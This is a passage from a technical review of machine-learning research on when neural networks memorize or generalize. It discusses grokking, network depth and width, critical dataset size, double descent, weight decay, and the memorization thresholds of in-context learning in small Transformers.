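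The success rates are also hard to attribute to depth. Murty and colleagues kept the width at 512, so deeper networks had more parameters. They tried three learning rates and found that the highest, 0.0001, worked best throughout, so a higher rate might have helped at some depths. Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Five successes, for example, would be consistent with a true rate from about 24% to 76%.

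Later work raises two problems with the measure. Qin and colleagues trained 50 networks per dataset and found that many alternated between the two rules, so a run can pass 80% and later fall below it. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) points out that a network can do well on the tense task by matching the verb to the first noun, without learning the grammatical rule.

Qin and colleagues did not vary depth, so their results don't test the inverted U. But they found that the training data could determine which rule the networks learned even when depth was fixed. When they trained networks on the question task without sentences that put a clause between the subject and its verb, none of the 50 learned the correct rule. The best depth may therefore depend on the data as well as on the training settings.

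### Separating depth from trainability

A newer experiment shows that a poor learning rate can look like a limit on depth. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers to follow up to 15 links around a shuffled loop of 16 items. They compared an ordinary 32-layer network, which had 25.7 million parameters, with a looped Transformer that passed its input through the same four layers eight times. The looped network therefore also performed 32 layers of computation, but with 3.2 million parameters.

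| Learning rate | 32 separate layers | 4 layers used 8 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 5 runs succeeded | 5 of 5 |
| 0.0003 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

At the highest learning rate, the ordinary network's training loss barely changed between steps 30,000 and 100,000. Cutting the rate to 0.0003 allowed four of five runs to succeed, and adding a training signal at intermediate layers allowed two of five to succeed at the original rate. A failed run may therefore reflect the training settings more than the network's depth, even if it has stopped improving.

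Depth still mattered, since no network with eight or fewer layers of computation, counting repeats, solved the task at the 0.001 rate. *Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that a Transformer needed at least two blocks to infer new modular arithmetic rules from examples in its input. Its deeper networks were also easier to train, so extra layers don't always make training harder. These minimum depths describe what the networks learned within the step budget. A shallower network might be able to represent the same rule even if training never finds it.

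Looping also helps separate depth from parameter count. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, argue that many reasoning problems require great depth but not necessarily many parameters. At equal depth, their looped Transformers did about as well as ordinary ones on reasoning but much worse on memorization, according to the summary in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026). *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) cites further work in which looping did not raise storage above about two bits per parameter.

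If these results apply to whether networks memorize or generalize first, adding loops could make a rule easier to learn without adding room to store answers. That would favour generalizing first, but none of these experiments compares T_mem with T_gen. Looped networks can still memorize first. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), they memorized combinations of facts, then generalized to new combinations of facts that had appeared in other combinations during training, and only later combined facts that had never appeared in any. Too many loops made their predictions worse.

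### What a clean test would hold fixed

A clean test would compare depths at the same parameter count. For a Transformer, going from 2 layers to 8 at a fixed count means roughly halving the width. The narrower width could also affect the results, since very narrow, deep networks stored less per parameter in the capacity measurements by Morris and colleagues. A second comparison at fixed width, or with looped layers, would help show which differences come from depth.

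The best depth for a language model can depend on its design. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) trained models of 16 to 64 layers on the same amount of text, making the deeper models narrower. The standard Transformer predicted new text best with 24 layers at both 374 million and 778 million parameters. A looped design with different residual connections also did best with 24 layers at the smaller size, but with 48 at the larger. Depth may also help more with handling familiar parts in new combinations than with prediction in general. *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that deeper models handled such combinations better, although most of the benefit came from the first few layers.

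The test would also need to tune the learning rate, weight decay and starting weights separately at each depth, then check that every network can fit random labels. Otherwise, a network that can't train would count as one that generalizes slowly. Every depth should get the same high step limit and many repeat runs, and unfinished runs should count as taking longer than the limit. Song and Ye came closest to this test by matching parameter counts across 2 to 10 layers, but their depth results were inconclusive.

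Until someone runs such a test, the best-supported claims are that networks need a minimum depth to learn some rules in practice, and that the right training settings change with depth. The evidence does not support a general claim that deeper networks grok more, or that 4-layer networks can't grok. The inverted U for grammar has been found only in one family of Transformers at a fixed width, and its cause is unknown.

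## Does a larger network need more data or less before it generalizes?

Wider networks generalized from fewer examples in a study of modular addition but needed more in a study of film reviews. The smallest training set from which a given network generalizes is called its critical dataset size. The most likely reason the two results differ is regularization, meaning weight decay and other methods that discourage overfitting. The review networks started with weights ten times larger than usual and had very little weight decay to shrink them. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

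### Fewer examples for modular addition

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, trained one-layer Transformers on addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible questions. They ran each combination of seven widths, from 32 to 64, and training sets of 2,000 to 4,000 questions 11 times. Networks of width 64 reached near-perfect accuracy on held-out questions with 3,000 training questions, while networks of width 32 needed about 4,000. Every network fitted its training questions within a few epochs, so those that generalized did so late.

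Varma and colleagues define the critical dataset size as the point where stored answers and the rule are equally efficient, but Huang, Hu and colleagues estimate it from the final held-out accuracy. That accuracy rises over a range of about 1,000 questions, and their figures of 3,000 and 4,000 mark the upper end of that range.

The efficiency argument alone doesn't show whether extra width helps the stored answers or the rule more. If the argument is right, the critical size fell in these networks because width helped the rule more.

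### How width changes the outcome

A wider network can also store more answers. Huang, Hu and colleagues confirmed this by giving all 12,769 questions random labels and counting how many each network learned. Combining this storage limit with the critical size gives four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Example | What the network does |
|---|---|---|
| Progression | width 8, 3,000 questions | stores some answers, then partly learns the rule |
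| Ungrokking | width 32, 2,600 questions | stores every answer and never generalizes |
| Semi-grokking | width 32, 3,000 questions | stores every answer, then partly generalizes |
| Grokking | width 64, 3,000 questions | stores every answer, then generalizes almost perfectly |

In progression, the network is too small to store the whole training set. Its training error stays above zero, so learning the rule still reduces the error, and accuracy rises on both training and held-out questions. This didn't happen with every random seed.

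In ungrokking, the network can store all the training answers, and the training set is small enough that storing them takes smaller weights than implementing the rule. Neither the training error nor weight decay then pushes the network toward the rule. Varma and colleagues used "ungrokking" for a network that generalizes and then loses the rule when trained further on a smaller dataset, but the networks described here never learned the rule.

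Semi-grokking occurs near the critical size, where the two solutions are about equally efficient and the network ends up with a mixture of them. In grokking, the rule is clearly more efficient, so weight decay gradually replaces the stored answers with it. The overall size of the weights falls as a network groks, but rises as a network in progression starts to generalize.

Huang, Hu and colleagues trained networks of 15 widths from 4 to 100. With 2,600 training questions, held-out accuracy first rose with width, then dropped to zero between widths 24 and 40, and partly recovered in wider networks. With 3,000 questions, accuracy only dipped between widths 28 and 36. With 4,000 or 5,000, it rose steadily with width.

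The dip disappears because the storage limit rises with width while the critical size falls. With plenty of data, any network wide enough to store everything is also wide enough for the rule to be more efficient. With little data, some networks are wide enough to store everything but too narrow for the rule to be more efficient. Widening a network can therefore hurt generalization at one width and help it at another, even on the same training set.

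With 4,000 or 5,000 questions, some of the smaller networks reached perfect accuracy on both training and held-out questions without memorizing everything first. Song and Ye's division networks of intermediate width did the same.

From the four outcomes, Huang, Hu and colleagues predicted that a harder rule would raise the critical size without changing how many answers a network can store, which would make the dip deeper. They tested this by replacing a + b with (a + b)² and training on 3,000 questions. Held-out accuracy fell to zero at width 24, which had not happened with ordinary addition.

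### More examples for film reviews

Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, trained Transformers to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They tried 16 widths from 16 to 256 and used between 10% and 100% of the 21,072 training reviews. They defined the critical size as the smallest number of examples at which a network fits its training data and reaches a chosen test accuracy, which was 80% for the reviews.

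As width increased, accuracy stayed below 80% over a larger range of dataset sizes, and average accuracy across all dataset sizes fell. When Zhu and colleagues compared networks with 2, 4 and 6 layers, the deeper ones also needed more reviews to generalize. However, wide networks trained on most of the data still had the highest accuracies.

The networks had plenty of room to memorize. With a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, a network of width 16 has some 480,000 weights just for representing the tokens, while the 21,072 labels contain only one bit each. Extra width increased the amount of data needed in the review study, although the map from the addition study would put all these networks far beyond the storage limit, where extra width should reduce it.

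Zhu and colleagues chose their training settings to produce grokking. They multiplied the starting weights by 10, used a weight decay of only 0.01 and turned off dropout. At their learning rate of 0.001, weight decay shrinks the weights by one part in 100,000 per step, so it would take about 230,000 steps to bring them back to their usual starting size by itself.

In one experiment, a one-layer network fitted its training reviews early but began to generalize only after about 350,000 steps, or roughly 2,100 passes through the full training set at 128 reviews per step. It then reached about 87% test accuracy.

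### Double descent

The dip in the addition study is an example of double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as a network grows. The error usually peaks when the network is just large enough to fit its training data. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) describes the same pattern for a model of fixed size as the dataset grows. The pattern can also appear as training continues. A standard demonstration, described in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024), uses image networks trained for up to 4,000 epochs with 15% of the labels deliberately wrong.

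A model that fits its data exactly can turn a small error in the data into a large error in its predictions. For example, a line has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points. If the points are at x = 1.0 and x = 1.1 and the second y-value is too high by 0.1, the slope is wrong by 1 and the prediction at x = 5 is wrong by 4. Fitting the line to many more points would average out the error. Using a model with many more adjustable numbers could also help, because many curves would then fit both points and training could find one with less extreme predictions elsewhere.

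Test error can fall again in very large networks, a pattern called double descent. According to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), this happens because the larger models in the second descent fit the training data about equally well but can have shorter descriptions. The paper also traces double descent to research done decades before today's networks.

Wrong labels make the peak easier to see, but they can't be the cause of the dip in modular addition, where every label is correct. That dip happens because some networks can memorize all the answers, and training doesn't push them to replace those answers with the rule.

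Morris and colleagues connected double descent to network capacity. They trained networks of different sizes on random sequences and on web text, and compared the information in each dataset with the network's capacity. Test loss rose as the information in the dataset approached the network's capacity, then fell rapidly once it exceeded that capacity.

On web text, networks began to generalize at around 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens, depending on their size. For example, a network that can store 25.1 million bits would fill up at 100,000 sequences if each contained about 250 bits that a good language model could not predict. Networks may generalize once full because they must reuse information across sequences, which forces them to learn general patterns.

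Since capacity is roughly proportional to parameter count, a network with twice as many parameters would need about twice as much data to fill it. By this measure, larger networks need more data before test loss starts its second fall. The review study also found that larger networks need more data, but filled capacity can't explain that result, because its networks generalized with plenty of capacity unused. Needing more data also doesn't mean that a larger network performs worse on a particular dataset, because this measure doesn't show how low the loss gets.

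### Why larger language models memorize more and still generalize better

Larger language models can reproduce more of their training text and also predict new text better. Memorization and generalization can increase together because a larger model has more capacity for both. Its training data are also usually far too large for it to store.

Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 500 tokens. Doubling its size would let it store more passages, but still only a tiny part of the data, so almost all of its success at prediction has to come from general patterns.

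The number of passes over the data also matters. When a model processes each passage only once, the training loss measures how well it predicts unseen text. Memorizing a passage reduces the loss on later batches only if part of it reappears, while learning a general pattern, such as a rule of grammar, helps on many later batches.

When a network makes thousands of passes over a small dataset, stored answers help each time the examples repeat. Once the network has stored them all, the training loss is close to zero and provides little pressure to learn a rule. Weight decay may then be the main force that can replace the stored answers, so its strength matters much more.

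Even in a single pass over a large corpus, some tasks are common and others are rare. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), the study of interference described earlier, argues that small models fail on rare tasks because common tasks take up the models' units. In its simplified model, each unit can hold one feature, and a feature's value is its strength multiplied by the frequency of its task.

Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25. Multiplying each strength by the task's share of the data gives these features values of about 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04. A rare task makes up the other 5% and has one feature of strength 1, which has a value of 0.05. A network with four units uses them all for the common task, while a network with five also learns the rare task.

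More data in the same proportions would not help the four-unit network, but raising the rare task's share to 7% would, because the rare task's feature would then be worth more than the common task's fourth feature. The paper therefore suggests that adding examples of a rare task may sometimes be cheaper than training a larger model.

The same study tested this in its language models. One of its invented tasks was modular addition with words in place of numbers, with 5,000 questions for training and 5,000 for testing. Only larger models trained on the task often enough grokked it. In the most frequent condition, each batch contained about 1,000 of the training questions, so each one would appear about 10,000 times over 50,000 batches. A small part of a corpus can therefore repeat thousands of times even when most of the corpus appears only once.

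Memorizing can help a model learn a rare rule, because a model that retains something from the last few examples can build on it when the next ones arrive. To test this, researchers kept the total number of examples the same but grouped them into larger, less frequent batches. Models did worse at the task when the gaps were wider, which suggests that they forgot between batches some of what they had learned.

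Mixing tasks can also make generalization much harder. Huang, Hu and colleagues trained networks on 3,000 addition questions together with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction questions that had random answers. With this mix, the networks had to be about 1,570 times larger to generalize on addition. The researchers suggest that a network needs spare capacity because it can never discard the random answers.

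Interference between the tasks is a more likely cause than limited storage capacity, since networks could be much smaller when each task had its own part of the feed-forward layer. Capacity can't be the whole reason, because 6,000 random answers contain about 41,000 bits, which some 80,000 parameters could store at half a bit each. Doubling the number of random answers also barely changed the size required.

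### What explains the conflict?

The best evidence that regularization can reverse the effect of size comes from language models trained on limited data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens. They first used the standard weight decay of 0.1 and tuned the learning rate and number of passes over the data for each size. The 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse on new text than the 600-million-parameter model.

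They then tuned weight decay as well. The best values were 0.8 for the smallest model, 1.6 for the next and 3.2 for the two largest, and loss now fell with every increase in size. Their fitted formula is

loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. It gives a loss of about 3.78 for the smallest model and 3.47 for the largest.

These models had enough capacity for memorization to matter. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the largest could store about 5 billion bits. The corpus contained roughly 1 billion bits, at about 5 bits per token.

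Kim and colleagues measured loss at a fixed amount of data, not the critical dataset size, but the two are closely related. If loss keeps falling as data are added, a model with a lower loss on 200 million tokens needs fewer tokens to reach the worse model's loss. So if the order of the losses reverses between two model sizes, the size that needs more data to reach that level changes too.

Double descent also depends on regularization. In simple regression models, theory predicts that the right amount of regularization removes the rise in test error. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size, and suggests that standard practices such as early stopping may explain this.

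The large starting weights in the review study may have mattered as much as the weak decay. If the weights in the final layer have the same typical size at every width, the output scores grow with the square root of the width, so a network of width 256 would start with scores about four times larger than those of a network of width 16. Kumar and colleagues found that a larger output scale makes training lazier, and lazy networks can need far more examples to generalize. Wider networks could therefore need more reviews, but Zhu and colleagues did not repeat the width comparison with ordinary starting weights.

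Training time may have added to the effect. A network that would generalize at step 600,000 appears to need more data if training stops at step 500,000. More data can also slow generalization. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) reports this for Transformers trained to fill in tables that score how well two short DNA sequences match. The networks reached 98% accuracy in the fewest updates with an intermediate amount of data and took longer with more, so a strict limit on updates could make a large dataset look worse than a smaller one.

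So and colleagues distinguish the critical dataset size, at which generalization first becomes possible, from the optimal size, at which it is fastest. In a simpler task, they traced part of the slowdown beyond the optimal size to the loss of accidental patterns that make the rule easier to start learning in small samples but fade as the sample grows.

The different definitions probably exaggerate the conflict but don't create it. Accuracy on modular addition rises steeply near the critical size, so the exact threshold makes little difference. Accuracy on reviews rises slowly, and when Zhu and colleagues cut the larger Yelp dataset to a tenth of its size, it fell by only about 5 percentage points. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of dataset size, losing 2 points for any other reason would multiply the critical size by about 2.5. Slightly lower accuracy in wider networks could therefore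 look like a much greater need for data.

Another difference is that addition has an exact rule, while some reviews are ambiguous. A network can fit the ambiguous reviews perfectly only by storing details that don't help with new ones. A wider network might do this more easily, especially with weak regularization.

But the critical size can differ even on the same task. Zhu and colleagues also trained a network of width 128 on addition modulo 113, with a weight decay of 1, and it generalized fully from about 2,000 questions. The networks of width 100 in the other study generalized only partly, even from 2,600. The small difference in width seems unlikely to explain this gap, so other training settings probably affect the critical size too.

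A direct test would train both kinds of network under both sets of conditions. The review networks would get ordinary starting weights and a weight decay tuned for each width, and the addition networks would get starting weights ten times larger and a weight decay of 0.01. Further runs would change only the starting weights or only the decay, to separate their effects.

| Main cause | Expected result |
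|---|---|
| Regularization or starting weights | changing these settings reverses the effect of width on both tasks |
| Task | wider networks need fewer addition questions but more reviews under all settings |
| Training time | the extra data that wide networks need shrinks as training continues |
| Definition | the effect of width changes with the accuracy threshold |

With the weak decay, training would have to continue well beyond the 230,000 steps needed to shrink the weights tenfold. Training for up to a million steps and recording accuracy throughout would show whether the wider networks needed more data or just more time.

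*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) uses a similar design for language models. It trains models of 25 million to 125 million parameters on 50 million to 800 million tokens, for 1 to 16 passes, with weight decays of 0.5, 1 and 3. Comparing how many tokens each model size needs to reach the same loss would show whether stronger weight decay reduces that number more for larger models than for smaller ones.

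## Does a network generalize because it lacks room to memorize, or because memorizing takes longer?

A transformer trained on a few tasks usually stores them in its weights. A transformer trained on many tasks learns to work out each one from the examples in its input, which also lets it solve tasks it has never seen. This switch to in-context learning can be sharp. The network may switch because it runs out of room to store the tasks, or it may have enough room but learn the general method before it finishes memorizing. Experiments on small transformers support both explanations, and in one of these models each explanation seems to account for a different threshold.

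### What each explanation predicts

Let K be the number of distinct tasks or items in the training set. The threshold is the value of K at which the network switches from memorizing to generalizing.

| Change to the network | If storage sets the threshold | If relative speed sets it |
|---|---|---|
| More storage, same speeds | threshold rises | no change |
| Faster memorizing, same storage | no change | threshold rises |
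| Slower generalizing, same storage | no change | threshold rises |
| Larger network | threshold rises | threshold rises if memorizing speeds up more than generalizing |

The last row shows why comparing networks of different sizes can't settle the question. Larger networks usually store more and also memorize faster, so either explanation can predict a higher threshold. A better test changes how fast a network memorizes or how fast it generalizes, without changing its capacity.

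### Storing labels or copying them

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, studied a task with K items. Each item is a list of 63 random numbers with a random label, +1 or −1. The network receives 100 labeled items, then one of them again without its label, and has to supply the label. It can store all K labels in its weights, or find the matching item in the input and copy its label.

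The test for copying used items the network had never seen. The test for storage used training items but left the matching item out of the input. The network had one attention layer followed by a three-layer feed-forward network with 512 units per layer. It switched from storing to copying at K of about 10,000. Near that value, runs that differed only in their random seed ended up either storing or copying, with few in between.

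The network seems to have had plenty of room to memorize at the threshold. Ten thousand labels contain 10,000 bits, and the feed-forward network has at least about 300,000 weights. Even at half a bit per weight, the low end of the capacity estimates for transformers, it could store 150,000 bits. When Nguyen and Reddy trained the feed-forward network alone, it memorized 10,000 labels almost perfectly.

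### How memorizing slows the generalizing circuit

To explain the switch, Nguyen and Reddy built a simplified model with two circuits, or parts of the network that each do one job. The feed-forward network only memorizes, and the attention layer only copies. Each produces a score for the label +1, and the two scores add:

probability of +1 = σ(z_mem + z_copy), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The copying circuit has just two adjustable numbers. β controls how strongly attention favours the matching item, and w controls how much the copied label counts. With N labeled items in the input, the matching item receives a fraction e^β / (e^β + N − 1) of the attention. For N = 100, that is 1% when β = 0, 60% when β = 5 and more than 99% when β = 10.

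Early in training, the two numbers change at the rates

dw/dt = (c/N) × (e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c/N) × w × e^β,

where c is the average probability that the memorizing circuit gives to the wrong label. The other quantity, c₂, lies between 0 and 1 and has little effect while w is small.

Before the network has memorized anything, c is one half. Once the memorizing circuit assigns 99% probability to the correct labels, c has fallen to 0.01, and the copying circuit learns 50 times more slowly at the same β and w. Memorizing has already removed most of the error, so the gradient that would improve copying is weak.

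Copying, in turn, barely affects the speed of memorizing at first, because until copying takes hold, it changes the loss only by an amount proportional to 1/N.

### The condition for generalizing

Because c multiplies both equations, one can think of the copying circuit as running on a clock that slows down as the network memorizes. The clock's reading at time t is

I_K(t) = 2 × ∫₀ᵗ c(t′) dt′.

With no memorizing, c stays at one half and the clock keeps normal time. To find how long copying then takes to develop, start with w = 0 and β = β₀, a number close to zero. Dividing the first equation by the second gives dw/dβ ≈ 1/w, so w ≈ √(2(β − β₀)). Substituting this into the second equation and integrating gives

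t_ICL ≈ √(2π) × N × e^(−β₀).

For N = 100 and β₀ = 0, this is about 251 units of time. The theory does not give the number of training steps in a unit.

The network learns to copy if its clock eventually reaches t_ICL, which means that

t_ICL < I_K(∞).

If I_K(∞) is infinite, the network always learns to copy eventually. This happens when the network can't store all the labels, because c then stays above zero however long training lasts. If I_K(∞) is finite, the network has room for all the labels, so the outcome depends on speed, and the network generalizes only if copying develops before I_K stops growing.

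Suppose c falls exponentially, as ½e^(−t/T), so that I_K(∞) equals T. If T is 200, the clock stops at 200, short of the required 251, and the network never learns to copy. If T is 300, the clock reaches 251 after about 540 units of time. Making memorizing 50% slower therefore lets the network learn to copy, even though it could store every label in both cases.

The integral can be infinite even without a storage limit. Nguyen and Reddy point out that this can happen when many items are so rare that the network doesn't memorize them. It would also happen if c fell in proportion to 1/t, even though memorization would eventually become perfect.

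### From memorization speed to a threshold

To find out which case applied, Nguyen and Reddy trained the feed-forward network alone on 500 to 50,000 labels. They found that throughout this range, c fell fast enough for the integral to be finite, and I_K(∞) grew roughly as K^0.7. Doubling the number of labels therefore multiplies the memorization time, in this sense, by about 1.6.

At the threshold K*, the two times are equal, so

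N × e^(−β₀) ∝ (K*)^0.7, and therefore K* ∝ N^(1/0.7) × e^(−β₀/0.7).

The predicted exponent is 1/0.7, or about 1.43, so doubling the number of items in the input should multiply the threshold by 2.7. Nguyen and Reddy then measured the threshold in the original transformer at several input lengths and found an exponent of 1.41.

This is strong evidence that speed sets the threshold in their network. The value 0.7 came from separate experiments without an attention layer, so they didn't choose it to fit the thresholds. A storage limit also doesn't explain why the threshold depends on input length, because the number of labels to store is the same at every length.

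Several other tests supported the theory. When Nguyen and Reddy replaced the items at every training step, which made memorizing impossible, the median time to learn copying grew in proportion to N. A two-layer transformer behaved the same way. The factor e^(−β₀) also implies that small differences in the starting weights can greatly change the time to generalize, and the measured times included a long tail of slow runs. When they trained about 250 networks at K = 9,666 for up to roughly 450,000 steps, most either learned to copy fairly early or not at all.

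Another test used inputs with exactly 50 labels of each type. In ordinary inputs, one label is usually slightly more common, so it is slightly more likely to be the answer. This weak clue pushes w in the right direction. The theory predicts that without it, some networks will start learning in the wrong direction. With balanced labels, the threshold was much higher and many networks never learned to copy.

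Nguyen and Reddy also tested the assumption that the two scores add. Once the network copies labels, its loss should be about e^(−w) when the input contains a match. Without a match, attention copies an unrelated label, which is wrong half the time, so the average loss should be about w/2. The loss without a match should therefore be about −½ times the logarithm of the loss with one, and the measured losses closely matched this prediction.

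These results don't rule out storage limits in other networks, as Nguyen and Reddy acknowledge.

### A network with two thresholds

Storage does seem to matter in a second task, which Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*. The network reads a sequence of states and predicts the next one. A Markov chain generates each sequence, so the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. With ten possible states, a chain is a table of 100 probabilities. Every training sequence comes from one of K chains.

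In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained a two-layer transformer of width 64 on sequences of up to 256 states. The network can generalize by counting which states have followed the current one. If the current state has occurred 20 times before and state 7 followed it eight times, the best estimate of the probability that state 7 comes next is (8 + 1) / (20 + 10), or 30%. The added 1 and 10 keep transitions that haven't occurred yet from getting a probability of zero.

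Alternatively, the network can identify which of the K chains produced the sequence and use the probabilities it has stored for that chain. This fails on new chains but requires seeing less of the sequence when the chain is familiar. In a comparison of ideal predictors for 128 chains, the memorizing predictor nearly reached its best performance after about 100 states, while the counting predictor needed about 10,000 to do comparably well. Memorizing therefore gives a lower training loss if the network can store the chains accurately enough.

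All the networks began by predicting from the overall frequency of each state, ignoring the order. What they did next depended on K.

| Number of chains | What the network does next |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | memorizes the chains without learning to count transitions |
| About 94 to 7,000 | learns to count transitions, then memorizes |
| Above about 7,000 | learns to count transitions and probably never memorizes |

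Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits behind these strategies. The network counts transitions using two attention layers. The first marks each position with the state before it, and the second finds the positions whose mark matches the current state and reads the states there.

When the network memorizes, its first feed-forward block converts each pair of neighbouring states into a list of numbers. The second attention layer averages these lists over the sequence to produce a task vector, which identifies the chain. The second feed-forward block combines the task vector with the current state to produce the stored probabilities. When Gibson and colleagues replaced one chain's task vector with another's, the network used the other chain's probabilities.

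### The lower threshold depends on speed

Gibson and colleagues located the lower threshold by measuring how strongly the second attention layer focused on matching positions. They classified a network as generalizing if this attention score passed 0.45 at any point in the first 10,000 training steps. The switch was again sharp. At K = 94, each of the 64 networks they trained either learned to count early or still had not learned after 50,000 steps.

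They explain this with a weighted average of the two circuits' predictions:

prediction = ϑ × p_count + (1 − ϑ) × p_mem.

Training gives more weight to the circuit that currently predicts better. A circuit's weight also scales its gradient, so when the counting circuit's weight ϑ is 0.1, it gets a tenth of the gradient it would get at ϑ = 1. A small early lead can therefore grow until the other circuit stops developing, even if that circuit would eventually have predicted better. Increasing the number of chains, K, slows memorizing but hardly affects how long counting takes to develop, so the network counts rather than memorizes when K is large enough.

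Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing each circuit's speed. In one experiment, they slowed the counting circuit by dividing the gradient for attention to the previous state by ten, and trained for ten times as many steps to allow for the slower learning. The threshold roughly doubled. A storage limit can't explain this, because the change didn't affect the network's design or the output it would give with any particular weights, so the network could store just as much as before.

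In the other experiment, the researchers gave the second feed-forward block the identity of the chain that had produced each sequence, so the network no longer had to recognize the chain. The threshold rose about tenfold. Further checks showed that supplying the chain's identity sped up memorizing at small K but didn't affect counting at large K. They also showed that the reduced gradient delayed counting without affecting memorizing.

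The experiment with the reduced gradient separates speed from capacity more cleanly than the other one. Identifying the chains gave the network extra information and 64 extra weights per chain, so it may have increased how many chains the network could store as well as how fast it stored them. The factors of two and ten also come from only four random seeds. Cutting one part of the gradient tenfold doesn't necessarily make the whole circuit take ten times longer to form, so the doubling does not show how the threshold scales with speed.

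A count of the weights also suggests that storage was not the problem at the lower threshold. The transformer has about 91,000 weights. Each chain has 90 independent probabilities, because each set of ten must add up to 1. So 94 chains have about 8,500 probabilities, which leaves about 11 weights per probability. With 7,000 chains, the network would have to store 630,000 probabilities, or about seven per weight. Even at 3.6 bits per weight, it would have only about half a bit for each probability.

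### The upper threshold behaves like a storage limit

To estimate the upper threshold, Gibson and colleagues measured the time from when the network learned to count until its training loss fell below the best loss counting can achieve. Getting below that loss requires some memorizing. The interval grew roughly as (K₂ − K)^(−2), where K is the number of chains and K₂ is the upper threshold, and the best fit gave K₂ ≈ 7,000. Ignoring a linear term in the full fit, the interval is four times as long at 4,000 chains as at 1,000, and 36 times as long at 6,000 as at 1,000.

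A second estimate comes from the share of chains that each network memorized. Beyond about 256 chains, networks memorized only some of them, and the share fell steadily as K grew. A straight line through these results reaches zero at about 5,000 chains. The two estimates agree fairly well, but both are extrapolations, because no finite training run can show that a network would never memorize.

To study what limits storage, Gibson and colleagues built a reduced model of the memorizing circuit. It receives pairs of neighbouring states directly, encodes them with one feed-forward block, averages the encodings into a task vector and decodes that vector with another block. The model has no attention layer that can match states, so they defined its threshold as the largest K at which its training loss was still lower than that of counting.

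This threshold grew roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector, up to a length of about 100, which is the number of entries in a transition table. Removing one of the decoder's two hidden layers lowered the threshold about tenfold, while adding a layer to the encoder made almost no difference. Recognizing the chain therefore seems easier than reproducing its probabilities, and the decoder is the main bottleneck.

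Gibson and colleagues call a storage limit the likely explanation for the upper threshold, but learning speed could still contribute. They trained each reduced model for 400,000 steps, so a decoder that learned too slowly would look like one that lacked capacity. Training the smaller decoder for much longer would help separate the two explanations. If its threshold kept rising towards the larger decoder's, speed would account for part of the difference.

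A longer task vector can also help the network generalize. A vector of about 100 numbers or more can carry all the transition frequencies in the current sequence, and the reduced model learned to use them to predict new chains when it was trained on enough chains. When it was trained on few chains, the model still memorized, even if the vector had room for all the frequencies. Extra width can therefore give the memorizing circuit more storage and give the network another way to generalize, and the number of training chains affects which one the network uses.

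### What the thresholds imply for larger networks

Nguyen and Reddy's formula shows how size would affect a threshold that depends on speed. Suppose a larger network memorizes s times faster and would learn the general method g times faster if it weren't memorizing. If I_K(∞) still grows as K^0.7, the threshold changes by a factor of

(s/g)^(1/0.7) ≈ (s/g)^1.43.

If memorizing becomes four times faster and generalizing doesn't change, the threshold, which is the number of tasks a network needs before it generalizes, rises about sevenfold. If generalizing also becomes twice as fast, the threshold rises by a factor of 2.7. If both speed up equally, the threshold stays the same. A larger network can therefore learn the general method faster and still need more tasks.

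Width may affect the counting circuit less than the memorizing one. Gibson and colleagues derived a simplified model of the counting circuit in which width has no effect. In this model, the time the circuit takes to form grows with sequence length N roughly as N / log N. This prediction held in simplified transformers trained with ordinary gradient descent but failed for the position encoding used in the main network. How fast the circuit forms also depends on the size of the starting weights, which designers often change with width. So the model doesn't show that g stays at 1 in practice.

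The reduced model suggests that more storage would let a network memorize more chains, which would raise the upper threshold. A full transformer's width limits the length of its task vector, so a wider transformer should have a higher upper threshold. A deeper decoder should also raise it.

If both thresholds rise, the effect of size depends on K. In a made-up example, the thresholds are 100 and 7,000 chains for a small network and 1,000 and 100,000 for a larger one.

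| Number of chains | Small network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | memorizes | memorizes |
| 500 | generalizes, then memorizes | memorizes |
| 10,000 | generalizes and stays that way | generalizes, then memorizes |
| 200,000 | generalizes and stays that way | generalizes and stays that way |

This pattern is an inference, because neither study measured how its thresholds depend on the width of the full network. Nguyen and Reddy kept the feed-forward width at 512. Gibson and colleagues varied the network's width in some supplementary tests, including one of what the task vector encodes, but did not report how either threshold changed with width. In the reduced model, they varied the task vector's length and the depth of the feed-forward blocks, but not the blocks' width.

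### Direct measurements of size

Park and colleagues varied width from 32 to 256 on the Markov chain task. The network of width 256 needed 1,024 chains before it learned to count transitions, 16 times as many as the network of width 64. They doubled the number of chains at each step, so the exact factor could be anywhere from about 8 to 32.

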